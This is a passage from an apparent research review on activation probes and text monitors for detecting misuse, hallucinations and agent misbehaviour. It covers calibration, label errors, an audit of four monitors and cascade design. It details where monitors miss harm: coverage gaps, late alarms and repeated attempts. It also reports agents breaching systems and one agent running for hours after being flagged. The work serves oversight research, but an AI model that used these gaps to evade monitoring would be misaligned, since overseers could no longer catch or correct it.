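The last two rows are the relevant ones when one session in 10,000 is harmful. Their unit counts are also bare minimums. The highest of 59 harmless scores is usually a much stricter threshold than the 5% limit requires. Its true false-positive rate averages 1.7%, and the extra strictness reduces detections. More units allow a lower threshold for the same limit. With 100 units the developer can use the second-highest score, and with 372 the twelfth-highest.

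The units counted must be independent. Fifty-nine messages from one conversation count as one unit, because whatever makes the first message score high probably affects the others.

The same statistics apply when a developer tests a finished monitor. A text monitor using Kimi K3 flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions at its 1% setting. Alfano and colleagues point out that the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate still extends to 0.12%, which would mean 1,200 false alarms in a million harmless sessions.

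This assumes that calibration and live traffic come from the same population. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK to a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from a curated collection. With so few prompts, the real rate could plausibly have been as high as about 9% by chance. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Updating the monitored model can also create a mismatch between calibration and live traffic.

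### Errors in the labels

A test can't measure false-positive rates far below the error rate of its own labels. Suppose a share e of the cases labelled harmless are in fact harmful. A good monitor will flag most of them, and the test will count each of those correct alarms as a mistake. If the monitor flags mislabelled cases as often as other harmful ones, its apparent false-positive rate will be

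(1 − e)f + ed

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 163,016 transcripts for training lie-detecting probes. In *Telling FIBS*, they compared their labels with the judgements of Claude Fable 5 and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.57% to 0.99%. Even an error rate this low can inflate a monitor's measured false-positive rate. If 0.74% of the transcripts labelled honest contained lies, a monitor with 90% detection and a true false-positive rate of 0.1% would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.77%. An operator relying on that figure would expect about 7,700 false alarms in a million sessions and get about 1,000.

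Researchers who recheck their false positives do find mislabelled examples. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a sample of eight false positives included a request to build software that hijacks a vehicle's controls. The request had been labelled "benign", so the detector's correct flag was counted as a false alarm. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabelled 84 responses on which an automated judge of jailbreaks had disagreed with a human label, without seeing either verdict. They found that two of the judge's ten false positives were real jailbreaks and that 16 of its 74 misses were not. Because the reviewers looked only at disagreements, their corrections could only improve the judge's figures. Cases where the judge and the first labeller had made the same mistake went uncorrected.

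Harmless examples mislabeled as harmful lower the measured detection rate instead. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 model responses that a standard automated test had classed as harmful, and found that only three contained harmful content someone could act on. Their definition of harm was stricter than the test's, so the other 37 were not necessarily all labeling errors. Because of this result, they interpret their detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harmful outputs prevented.

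Labels can also make a monitor look more accurate than it is. If a language model labels both the training and the test data, as with the Iris probe, the probe can learn the labeller's mistakes and be scored as correct when it repeats them. Alfano and colleagues also excluded unlabelled chunks from their chunk-level results, so their chunk detection rate applies to the clearer cases.

Mislabelled cases push the threshold up during calibration. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the usual Neyman-Pearson rule becomes too conservative with noisy labels, and corrects it by choosing a lower score as the threshold. The problem is worst in small samples. If a developer has 59 supposedly harmless sessions and one is really an attack, that session may well have the highest score, in which case it alone sets the threshold.

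Random production traffic partly avoids the problem. If a developer labels all of it harmless, the share of wrong labels equals the base rate of harmful traffic, perhaps 0.01%. Cunningham and colleagues ran their complete system, which combines a probe with other classifiers, on production traffic without letting it act, and it flagged 0.05%. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of the traffic. This figure doesn't measure misses, which a developer can find only by examining unflagged traffic.

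### A fair comparison with text monitors

To measure what activations contribute, a developer has to compare the probe with a text monitor that has the same information at the same time. A text monitor that is given the model's reply has an unfair advantage over a probe that scores the prompt before the model replies. The probe can also have an unfair advantage, because activations may depend on hidden reasoning or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that the text monitor doesn't receive.

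Hollinsworth and colleagues gave their text monitors an agent's transcript up to and including the step that the probe was scoring. They withheld the agent's reasoning and system prompt because they expect that future models' reasoning may not be available or reliable. On one set of agent tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best text monitor. This one-point lead doesn't show how the probe would compare with a monitor that also receives the reasoning.

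The Iris comparison tested the probe and the text monitors under different conditions. The text monitors received complete chunks with their boundaries already marked, which Alfano and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for live use. For the coding data, the text monitors judged whole sessions, or large parts of the longest ones, while the probe scored every token and so had far more opportunities for a false alarm. But the probe had been trained on a million labelled chunks, while the text monitors were general-purpose models working from a written policy.

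Coarse scoring scales can also skew comparisons between monitors. These text monitors gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so many sessions shared a score. Suppose 0.4% of harmless sessions score above 80 and another 2% score exactly 80. To keep the false-alarm rate within a 1% limit, the operator can raise alarms only for scores above 80, which gives the text monitor a rate of 0.4%. A probe with finer scores can run at almost 1%, so it will seem to detect more partly because its threshold lets through more false alarms.

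*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2026) removed most of these differences by using the same kind of monitor on both sides of the comparison. The monitor is a set of small trained additions to the model that switch on after a conversation ends and answer a question about it, such as whether a user's hint changed the model's answer. One version used the model's original computations. For the others, the researchers ran the model again on altered copies of the conversation: a paraphrase, the whole exchange pasted into a single message, or the same exchange with a system prompt added. Every version had to predict what the model had done originally. The version with the original computations consistently performed best, but its AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than the best alternative's. Most of what these monitors detected was therefore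 available from the conversation's content, without the computations that had produced the answer.

### An audit of four monitors

Gao applies nearly all of these requirements together. Before each test, the developer must state what the monitor predicts, what information is available and when, which cases are too similar to appear in both calibration and test, and what counts as one unit. The developer must also name the text-based comparator, the calibration method and the costs. Gao then locks the thresholds for false positive rates of 5% and 10%, each with 95% confidence, before looking at the test results.

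The audit covers four settings:

- **Models Under Pressure:** whether an input describes a high-stakes situation.
- **LASR:** whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, predicted before it writes anything.
- **AgentDojo:** whether an agent will carry out an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output, predicted just after the agent receives it.
- **ST-WebAgentBench:** whether an agent using customer-management software will fail its task, predicted before each action in the browser.

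In each setting, Gao tested a text-based monitor, an activation monitor and a combination of the two. The table gives the results for the combination.

| Setting | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | Detection, 5% setting | Actual false positives, 5% setting | Detection, 10% setting | Actual false positives, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
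| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | none possible | none possible | none possible | none possible |

The monitor in the first row detects 64% despite an AUROC of 0.957, partly because calibration data were scarce. With only 69 harmless inputs, Gao had to use their highest score as the threshold, which produced 0.7% false positives when 5% were allowed. More harmless inputs would probably have permitted a lower threshold and more detections. In LASR, the scores themselves were the main obstacle. When Gao tried a 5% threshold without the confidence requirement, the activation monitor's detection rate rose only from 72% to 75%.

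LASR also produced a case where a monitor became more useful while its AUROC fell. Gao retrained the activation monitor with a focus on false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected more (81% instead of 78%) with fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory test on results Gao had already seen, and a similar attempt for the 5% setting made detection worse.

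The AgentDojo test used the open model Qwen2.5-7B and gave the agent ten attempts at each case. A monitor that averaged activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. The AUROC compares single attempts, whereas the threshold is set per case and has to stay above the highest score from up to ten harmless attempts. Gao's main activation monitor, chosen in advance, used only the last token's activations and detected two of the 38.

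At the 10% setting, the main monitor raised false alarms in 18.7% of the 75 cases with a harmless attempt, and the combined monitor in 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, a rate of at least 18.7% would have had a probability of about 0.2%. Both sets came from the same benchmark but differed in the tasks the user had given the agent, which was apparently enough to make the calibration inaccurate. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor's two false alarms were both in tasks involving the messaging service Slack, so its false alarm rate was 14% in harmless Slack cases, compared with 2.7% in harmless cases overall.

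In ST-WebAgentBench, the agent's many actions came from only 23 independent harmless task templates, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false-positive rate was technically zero, but Gao declines to report that as a success.

Gao sorts the results into three levels of claim. The lowest, "representation accessibility", requires a probe fixed in advance to rank new cases well. "Restricted predictive value" also requires activations to improve on a competitive text-based monitor given the same information, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. "Alarm-policy validity" adds a locked threshold, enough harmful test cases, false positives within the limit and a minimum detection rate, which Gao set at 80% for all four settings.

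None of the four reached the top level. Models Under Pressure and LASR reached the middle level. At the 5% setting, adding activations to the text-based monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% in Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% in LASR. The Models Under Pressure comparison is weaker than it looks because its text-based monitor used only word statistics. In AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench, activations did not reliably improve on text, so both stayed at the lowest level.

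Models Under Pressure and LASR could not have reached the top level, because Gao had seen earlier results from both and had not fixed a minimum number of test cases beforehand, which the rules require. Gao also says that the 80% minimum is a choice. A probe that detects 64% of harmful cases at 0.7% false positives could still be useful in a cascade.

The agent results rest on little data. AgentDojo had 38 harmful cases where Gao had planned for at least 40, and both agent tests used one layer of one small model. The results also depend heavily on using ten attempts per case. When Gao recalculated with one attempt per case, the text-based monitor's detection rate at the 10% setting ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. Gao did not measure the cost of reviewing alarms or blocking actions. Gao also did not choose the four settings at random, so the audit can't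 show how often activation monitors fail in practice.

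## How well do activation monitors detect what they are trained to detect?

Published detection rates for activation monitors range from under 50% to over 90% of target cases. Much of the difference comes from what the monitor is trained to detect, the threshold, and how closely the test data resemble the training data. The most informative studies therefore run a probe and a text monitor on the same cases.

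### High-stakes conversations

Gao's audit compared activations with word statistics alone for detecting high-stakes inputs, such as requests to a chatbot for medical or investment advice. The task comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, in which McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with language models of up to 70 billion parameters.

The training examples were all synthetic. When McKenzie and colleagues prompted GPT-4o directly for examples, the results relied too much on particular words, so they had it generate situations first, then write messages for each one in a range of tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages rated 4 to 7. Finally, they removed messages that a word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

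The researchers trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on 6,461 examples from six other collections, which included medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests to agents that use tools. Half the examples in each collection were high-stakes. Some of the text monitors they compared with the probes were ordinary language models given a written instruction, and others were fine-tuned on the same synthetic examples as the probes.

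The probes averaged an AUROC of more than 0.91 across the six collections, about the same as fine-tuned text monitors of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They did better than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B but worse than the two largest prompted models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best text monitor, and even the prompted Llama-3.1-8B did better than the probes. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the text monitors could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

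Even these rates probably overstate how well every monitor in the comparison would perform on live traffic. GPT-4o labelled the test examples too, and the researchers again dropped those it found ambiguous, which an operator can't do with live conversations. People who checked a sample of the labels mostly agreed with them, but they agreed less often on the datasets where "high stakes" was harder to apply, and the probes also did worse on those datasets.

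The probes that did best used every token, including one that averaged the token scores. Probes that used only the last token consistently did badly. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, but averaging hides the signal from a short harmful passage in a long document. A method of combining token scores that works well for one target can therefore work badly for another.

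About 100 hand-written prompts exposed some crude mistakes. The best probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency". Jokes or padding could lower the score of a serious request. For example, a request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

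Adding just 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used, taken from a collection's own development data, clearly improved the probes. With more of these examples, they overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest text monitor. The synthetic examples still helped when combined with 256 of the new ones. However, McKenzie and colleagues did not give their fine-tuned text monitors the same extra examples, so the probes' lead may come from better training data rather than from the activations.

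The probe was also tested as the first stage of a cascade. It scored every conversation, and a text monitor then checked those with scores closest to the median, where the probe was least certain. The final score for these was the average of the two. In this cascade, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B needed to check only 40% of conversations to match its performance alone on all of them. The probe and a less accurate text monitor together also outperformed either one alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes. No cascade beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B running on every conversation, though some came close with a fraction of the compute.

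Routing by the median works when half the conversations are high-stakes, because the median then falls near the boundary between high-stakes and ordinary conversations. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary conversations, and the operator would run the text monitor on them for little benefit. Routing the highest-scoring conversations would work better in that case, and the savings measured on balanced data might not hold for that traffic.

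### Cyber misuse

Alfano and colleagues report much higher detection rates for the Iris probe. They work for Beam's developer, Reflection AI, which benefits if the probe looks effective.

Their main test used 6,282 agent sessions kept out of training, 2,828 of which contained harm. The text monitors applied a written cyber policy to one chunk at a time, with the earlier conversation as context. The table compares Iris with the text monitor running on Kimi K3. Both used thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, and the text monitor was calibrated separately for coding sessions.

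| Test | Iris: harmful detected | Iris: harmless flagged | Kimi K3: harmful detected | Kimi K3: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks | 93.1% | 10.8% | 72.7% | 7.2% |
| Whole sessions | 94.1% | 5.4% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| Isolated requests | 78.7% | 5.7% | 75.5% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | – | 0.56% | – | 0.03% |

Iris's 20-point lead on chunks comes partly from a more permissive threshold, since it also flagged more of the harmless chunks. But the probe still outperformed two text monitors when the comparison was better matched. At its stricter 1% setting, Iris detected 65.0% of harmful chunks and flagged 1.6% of harmless ones. At their 5% settings, text monitors running on GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected fewer harmful chunks (60.6% and 52.0%) and flagged more harmless ones (5.1% and 3.5%).

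The text monitors performed worst on the model's own reasoning, actions and replies. Iris detected 94.7% of harmful chunks in users' requests and 92.4% in the model's output, while Kimi K3 detected 84.9% and 67.5%. In one synthetic session, a user presents the destruction of a billing database as routine work for a departing customer. Iris flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out, while the Kimi K3 monitor flagged neither.

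The probe's lead shrinks to 1.5 points on whole sessions, a difference that could be due to chance. Harmful sessions contain almost nine harmful chunks each on average, and a monitor needs to flag only one of them to get full credit. The probe's advantage reappears when false alarms have to be rare. At the 1% setting, the probe detected 80.2% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 detected 64.9%, and the probe raised slightly fewer false alarms.

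A session also counts as detected if the first alarm comes after the first harmful chunk. At the 5% setting, the first alarm came during that chunk in 1,586 sessions, before it in 279, and after it in 795 (28%). In the other 168 sessions, no alarm came. A late alarm may still stop the worst of the harm, because the first harmful chunk is sometimes only a request. But the 94% detection rate overstates how often an operator could intervene at the first sign of misuse.

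#### Where the false alarms fall

Iris flagged 0.8% of the chunks in wholly harmless sessions and 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful sessions. These rates imply that about 96% of its false alarms on chunks came from harmful sessions. These false alarms may not matter to an operator who plans to suspend the whole session, but they are a serious problem for one who wants the model to continue whenever it refuses or turns to harmless work, which is one of the main reasons for labelling chunks.

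Some of these alarms may be correct. Alfano and colleagues inspected flagged chunks from harmful sessions and found that many seemed to contain harm the labelling model had missed. They left the labels and the published rates unchanged. Other alarms may be mistakes, perhaps because the probe's memory of a harmful request keeps its score high for too long. A count of each kind would show how well Iris locates harm, but the inspection was informal and produced none.

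#### Labels for chunks and labels for sessions

Alfano and colleagues tested what chunk labels contribute by training pairs of probes that differed only in their labels. One probe in each pair had a label for every chunk, and the other had a single label for the whole session. They scored both with a partial AUROC that counts only false-positive rates below 10%, scaled so that chance gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. These are the results for one of the three pairs.

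| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Flagging harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| One per session | 0.654 | 0.624 | 0.960 |

The other two pairs showed the same pattern. When labels apply to whole sessions, training rewards a high score anywhere in a harmful session, even on a harmless chunk. The probe can therefore become very good at recognizing harmful sessions while giving high scores to the wrong parts of them. An operator who reviews sessions after they end might prefer such a probe, but it would be a poor choice for interrupting replies.

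The probe's memory also helps mainly with locating which chunks to flag within a session. Alfano and colleagues compared Iris, which is recurrent, with a small neural network that scores each token from its current activation alone. Adding memory raised the partial AUROC from 0.835 to 0.884 for chunks, but only from 0.939 to 0.950 for sessions. The two designs performed about equally with 10,000 labelled chunks, but Iris did better as the training set grew and was still improving at a million chunks.

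#### What the labels and averages leave out

All these rates measure agreement with the language-model judge, and they exclude the ambiguous chunks that the judge did not label. A misuse monitor is likely to be least accurate on those chunks, so the detection rate across all chunks would probably be lower.

The judge could make many calls on a single chunk, while each text monitor could make only one. Alfano and colleagues point out that Iris can therefore beat a text monitor without being better than the slow procedure that produced its training labels. In this respect, the probe is a fast approximation of a text monitor that makes many calls per chunk.

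The averages also combine easy and hard sources. At the 1% setting, Iris detected 92.1% of harmful sessions from the company's synthetic red-teaming campaign but 72.7% of those from deployment. It flagged 0.2% of harmless synthetic sessions and 1.3% of harmless deployment sessions. Deployment data make up about half of the test, so a test made only of synthetic sessions would have produced a higher detection rate and a lower false-positive rate.

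The Iris probe compares worst with text monitors on isolated requests. When both used their 1% settings, Iris detected more harmful requests than the DeepSeek monitor but raised 15 false alarms to DeepSeek's one. At its 5% setting, DeepSeek raised a similar number of false alarms (17) and detected 74.8% of harmful requests, compared with 67.6% for Iris at its 1% setting. Iris was trained on long agent sessions, and its memory is of almost no use on a single request.

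#### Other commercial monitors

The interpretability company Goodfire has also built cyber monitors. Lubana, Watts and colleagues described its monitors for Kimi K3 in October 2026. Alfano and colleagues note that Goodfire has not openly released the software that runs them inside the serving engine, which makes the work harder for outsiders to repeat. Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for integrating their own monitors.

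Goodfire's investors and potential buyers include companies that use such monitors. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Anthropic is a backer and that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. The same commercial interest applies to Goodfire's work on reward hacking. Lubana also co-authored the high-stakes study, though LASR Labs, a research programme, funded its lead authors, and the paper includes many results unfavourable to probes.

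### Invented facts

Language models sometimes invent names, dates or citations, an error known as hallucination. Text monitors have trouble detecting these errors because an invented citation can look exactly like a real one. Existing methods for checking long answers split them into individual claims and search for evidence on each, which is too slow to do while the model is writing.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used such a search to train a probe instead. They asked models for detailed answers about subjects such as court cases, famous people and scientific topics. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, such as people, places, dates and citations, and searched the web to check whether each was correct. The probe learned to predict these verdicts from the activations of the model that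 wrote the answer. Each entity's score was the highest score among its tokens.

The main comparisons were with measures of the model's uncertainty. One of these, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. The table gives results for long answers by Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | AUROC | Detection at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
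| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with trained additions to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

The additions in the last row, called LoRA adapters, are small sets of extra weights in the model's earlier layers. They make errors easier for the probe to detect, but they can also change what the model writes, so this version is not a passive monitor. Obeso and colleagues could make the change very small by penalizing it during training, with little loss of accuracy.

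The linear probe's lead was less consistent on short answers. On trivia questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.918, while a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token had an AUROC of 0.938. A fact can be phrased in fewer ways in a short answer, so uncertainty about the words may be a better guide to uncertainty about the fact than it is in a long answer. Long answers are closer to how people use these models.

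A false-positive rate of 10% per entity is very high for a finished product. An answer with 50 correct names and dates would contain about five false alarms. Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that stopped and declined to answer when the probe's score passed a threshold. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers. They judge the probes too unreliable for production.

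Errors in the labels make the true accuracy hard to determine. When the researchers inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of them but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as unsupported. If the same rates applied to ordinary answers and one entity in five was invented, about 44% of the "invented" labels would be wrong, and a perfect probe would appear to miss those entities. The real share may be quite different, because models' own inventions may not resemble inserted errors. Even so, the measured detection rate of 72% could be well below the true rate.

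The probes also worked on text that their model hadn't written. Obeso and colleagues trained detectors on five models and ran each one on the other models' answers, and the AUROC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. Much of the signal must therefore be available to any capable model that processes the text, even if it didn't produce the error. Detectors built on larger models also did better, perhaps because those models know more facts, though these detectors also had more trainable weights.

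The choice of comparator matters because a language model that reads the finished answer, with or without a web search, might do as well as the probe or better. Obeso and colleagues tested a version in which the model judged its own sentences, but their main results compare probes with uncertainty measures. Those results establish that, for long answers, activations are more informative than the model's uncertainty, but not that a probe beats a good text monitor.

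### When do probes beat text monitors?

The probes did best when they had trained on many examples resembling the test. Iris trained on a million chunks from the same sources as its main test, labelled by the same judge, but it fell behind on isolated requests. The high-stakes probes trailed the best text monitor until they were also trained on examples from the test collections. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* reports better results for probes on GPT-4o, where some beat prompting even without training on such examples. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that study's training data, which were real and closer to its tests, and partly to the effort they put into their own prompts.

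A text monitor can also learn from examples, but Alfano and colleagues did not fine-tune one on the chunks used to train Iris. Their results therefore don't show how much the activations helped and how much the training data did.

McKenzie and colleagues ran a smaller comparison of this kind by fine-tuning text monitors on the same synthetic examples as the probes. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a higher AUROC than the probes, while Gemma-3-12B had a lower one. The fine-tuned models' results also varied widely with the random seed, so the comparison does little to settle which method makes better use of the same data.

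A larger text monitor is usually harder for a probe to outperform. Anthropic found that linear probes matched a separate jailbreak classifier with 2% as many parameters as the monitored model, which would be 1.4 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter model. The high-stakes probes matched much larger text monitors, though on a different task. Anthropic also retrained the monitored model's final layer as a detector, and this outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. But an operator who can afford it may use a text monitor more capable than the monitored model, while a probe can use only what that model has computed.

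Cost can also limit how much a text monitor checks. In one of their tests on agent sabotage, Hollinsworth and colleagues saved money by running their text monitors only on every fourth step and the last step of each task, or 26% to 28% of all steps. The probes scored every step. Each text monitor received the transcript so far, so it could still notice sabotage in a step it had skipped, but up to three steps late. Comparing the monitors only on steps that both scored would leave out this advantage of the probes.

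Text monitors may also fail to return a score. Some of the commercial models that Hollinsworth and colleagues used refused to judge certain steps, and sometimes the provider blocked the request. For some monitors, the researchers counted a refusal as the highest suspicion score. This rule helps if refusals occur mostly on sabotage, but it could cause many false alarms for an operator who monitors legitimate security work. Refusals and blocked requests don't affect a probe, because it needs no reply from a language model.

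Some methods fall between the two. Prompted probing needs fewer training examples than an ordinary probe and generalizes well to new data. When there isn't enough compute for it, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* recommends sparse autoencoders, networks that convert each activation into a longer list of mostly zeros for a probe to score. In that study, these probes outperformed probes on raw activations. McKenzie and colleagues did not use sparse autoencoders because other researchers had found them unreliable for monitoring.

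A text monitor is still easier to set up for a new target, because a probe has to be trained on labelled examples. Alfano and colleagues hope to develop probes that accept a written description of what to detect, which would remove the need to train a new probe for every policy.

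## How much does a monitor reduce the risk of harm?

However accurate a monitor is, it prevents nothing until someone or something acts on its alarms. The monitor has to be running on the traffic where the harm occurs, it has to raise the alarm in time, and the response has to work. If these steps are independent,

share of harm prevented = coverage × detection in time × success of the response

Suppose an operator monitors 90% of its traffic, the monitor detects 93% of harmful sessions in time, and the response stops 80% of the sessions that raise an alarm. Together these prevent 67% of harmful sessions (0.90 × 0.93 × 0.80), compared with the 93% that would be reported for the probe alone. Out of 100 harmful sessions, 10 run without a monitor, about 6 raise no alarm in time, and about 17 continue despite the alarm. Raising detection from 93% to 99% would increase the share prevented only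 to 71%, while raising the success rate of the response from 80% to 95% would increase it to 80%.

The assumption of independence matters most for coverage, because operators can easily measure what share of all traffic is monitored, but not what share of harmful traffic is. If half of the harmful sessions fell in the unmonitored 10%, the same monitor and response would prevent only 37% of the harm (0.50 × 0.93 × 0.80).

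The formula also counts every harmful session equally, although one session may do far more damage than all the others combined. It should count only attempts that would have succeeded without the monitor. An alarm on a request that the model would have refused anyway prevents no harm, so we can learn little about risk from a test made up largely of such requests.

### Coverage, timing and response

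The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face's systems by agents is an example of a coverage failure. According to OpenAI's report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the monitor OpenAI now runs on agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got in, but it was not running at the time. An earlier alert does not establish that staff would have stopped the breach. Henry adds that, as far as the public reports show, nobody examined the model's activations during the incident either.

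In July 2026, 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was eligible for monitoring, according to figures from the evaluator METR reported in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026). METR put the share at roughly 75% to 94% for agents using another internal interface.

The timing of flags can affect risk reduction as much as coverage does. The Iris probe eventually flagged 94% of harmful sessions, but it had flagged only 66% by the end of the first harmful chunk. With the coverage and response rates from the example above, the monitor would prevent 68% of harm at the first flagging rate and 48% at the second. The applicable estimate depends on when the harm becomes irreversible.

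An inline probe can stop a reply within a token or two, but many alarms go to people, who are slower. In one case where an agent misbehaved, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after that (OpenAI's timeline, linked in Rein (2026), *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*). A count of detections would score this case as a success, but whether it was one depends on what the agent did in those hours. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though somebody still has to give that order.

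The threshold affects how well reviewers respond to alarms as well as the detection rate. A lower threshold catches more harmful sessions, but it also produces more false alarms, and a reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may dismiss the next real one too. An operator who assumes that reviewers will respond as well as before may overestimate the benefit of lowering the threshold.

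### When the same person tries again

A detection rate of 93% means that a single harmful attempt has a 7% chance of passing. People who want something badly enough will try more than once. If the monitor blocks each flagged attempt but lets the person continue, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52%

The operator can greatly reduce this without improving the probe. If the first alarm closes the account, the person succeeds only if the first attempt passes, which has a 7% chance. Closing the account at the third alarm reduces it less, because the person fails only if the monitor flags all of the first three attempts.

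| Response to an alarm | Chance that at least one of up to ten attempts passes |
|---|---|
| Block the attempt, leave the account open | 52% |
| Close the account at the third alarm | 20% |
| Close the account at the first alarm | 7% |

These figures assume that each person uses only one account. If someone came back with nine more accounts, the chance would return to 52%, so closing accounts reduces the risk only to the extent that the operator can recognize returning users.

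Real attempts are not independent either. If a monitor misses 7% of requests because it always misses certain kinds, someone who wants one of those kinds succeeds every time, and repeating any other request doesn't help. The chance that at least one of ten attempts at the same thing passes would then be below 52%, but closing the account would protect less than the table suggests, because some people would never raise an alarm.

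Closing accounts is also a heavy penalty for a false alarm. With a false-positive rate of 1% per session, a harmless user has a 63% chance of losing the account within 100 sessions. At 0.05%, the chance is still about 5%. A probe alone usually gives far too many false alarms for strong responses like this, so operators who want to use them commonly have something else check the probe's alarms first.

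### Sending the alarms to a second reviewer

In the earlier base-rate example, a monitor raised 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones in a million sessions, of which 100 were harmful. Suppose a second reviewer, perhaps a large language model, checks the 10,089 flagged sessions and, like the monitor, detects 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, it confirms 81 of the 90 correct alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, and the reviewer examines only 1% of the traffic.

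Using two stages means that nine more sessions are missed. A session counts as detected only if both stages flag it, so the detection rates multiply, and 0.90 × 0.90 is 81%. The usual remedy is to lower the probe's threshold. The last row of this table assumes that this gives the probe a detection rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Arrangement | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms | Precision | Share of traffic the reviewer examines |
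|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | – |
| Reviewer alone, on everything | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 100% |
| Probe, then reviewer | 81 | 100 | 45% | 1% |
| Probe with a lower threshold, then reviewer | 88 | 500 | 15% | 5% |

The arithmetic depends on the assumption that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. Harmless sessions that a probe wrongly flags, such as those in which a security team tests its own network, are likely to be hard for a language model to classify too. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 10% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, the third row would have 1,000 false alarms and a precision of 7.5%. A developer can't work out how well a cascade performs from separate tests of its two stages, so the developer has to test them together.

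### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues published the fullest account of such a test in January 2026. In their system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with weapons, a linear probe decides which exchanges go to a second classifier, a version of the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

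so the second stage doesn't simply overrule the first. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25.

#### Tests on recorded jailbreaks

Before assembling the system, Cunningham and colleagues compared its parts on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract harmful information. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe, fewer than against a separate language-model classifier about a third the size of the Haiku one, and slightly more than against the Haiku one.

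Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and much better than combining the two language-model classifiers, apparently because the probe makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks by each classifier's score. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two language-model classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data.

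Two details weaken these results slightly. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each combination on the same attacks they used to test it, although equal weights did nearly as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did, so a monitor set to a fixed refusal rate on ordinary conversations may refuse chemists at a higher rate.

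#### Cost

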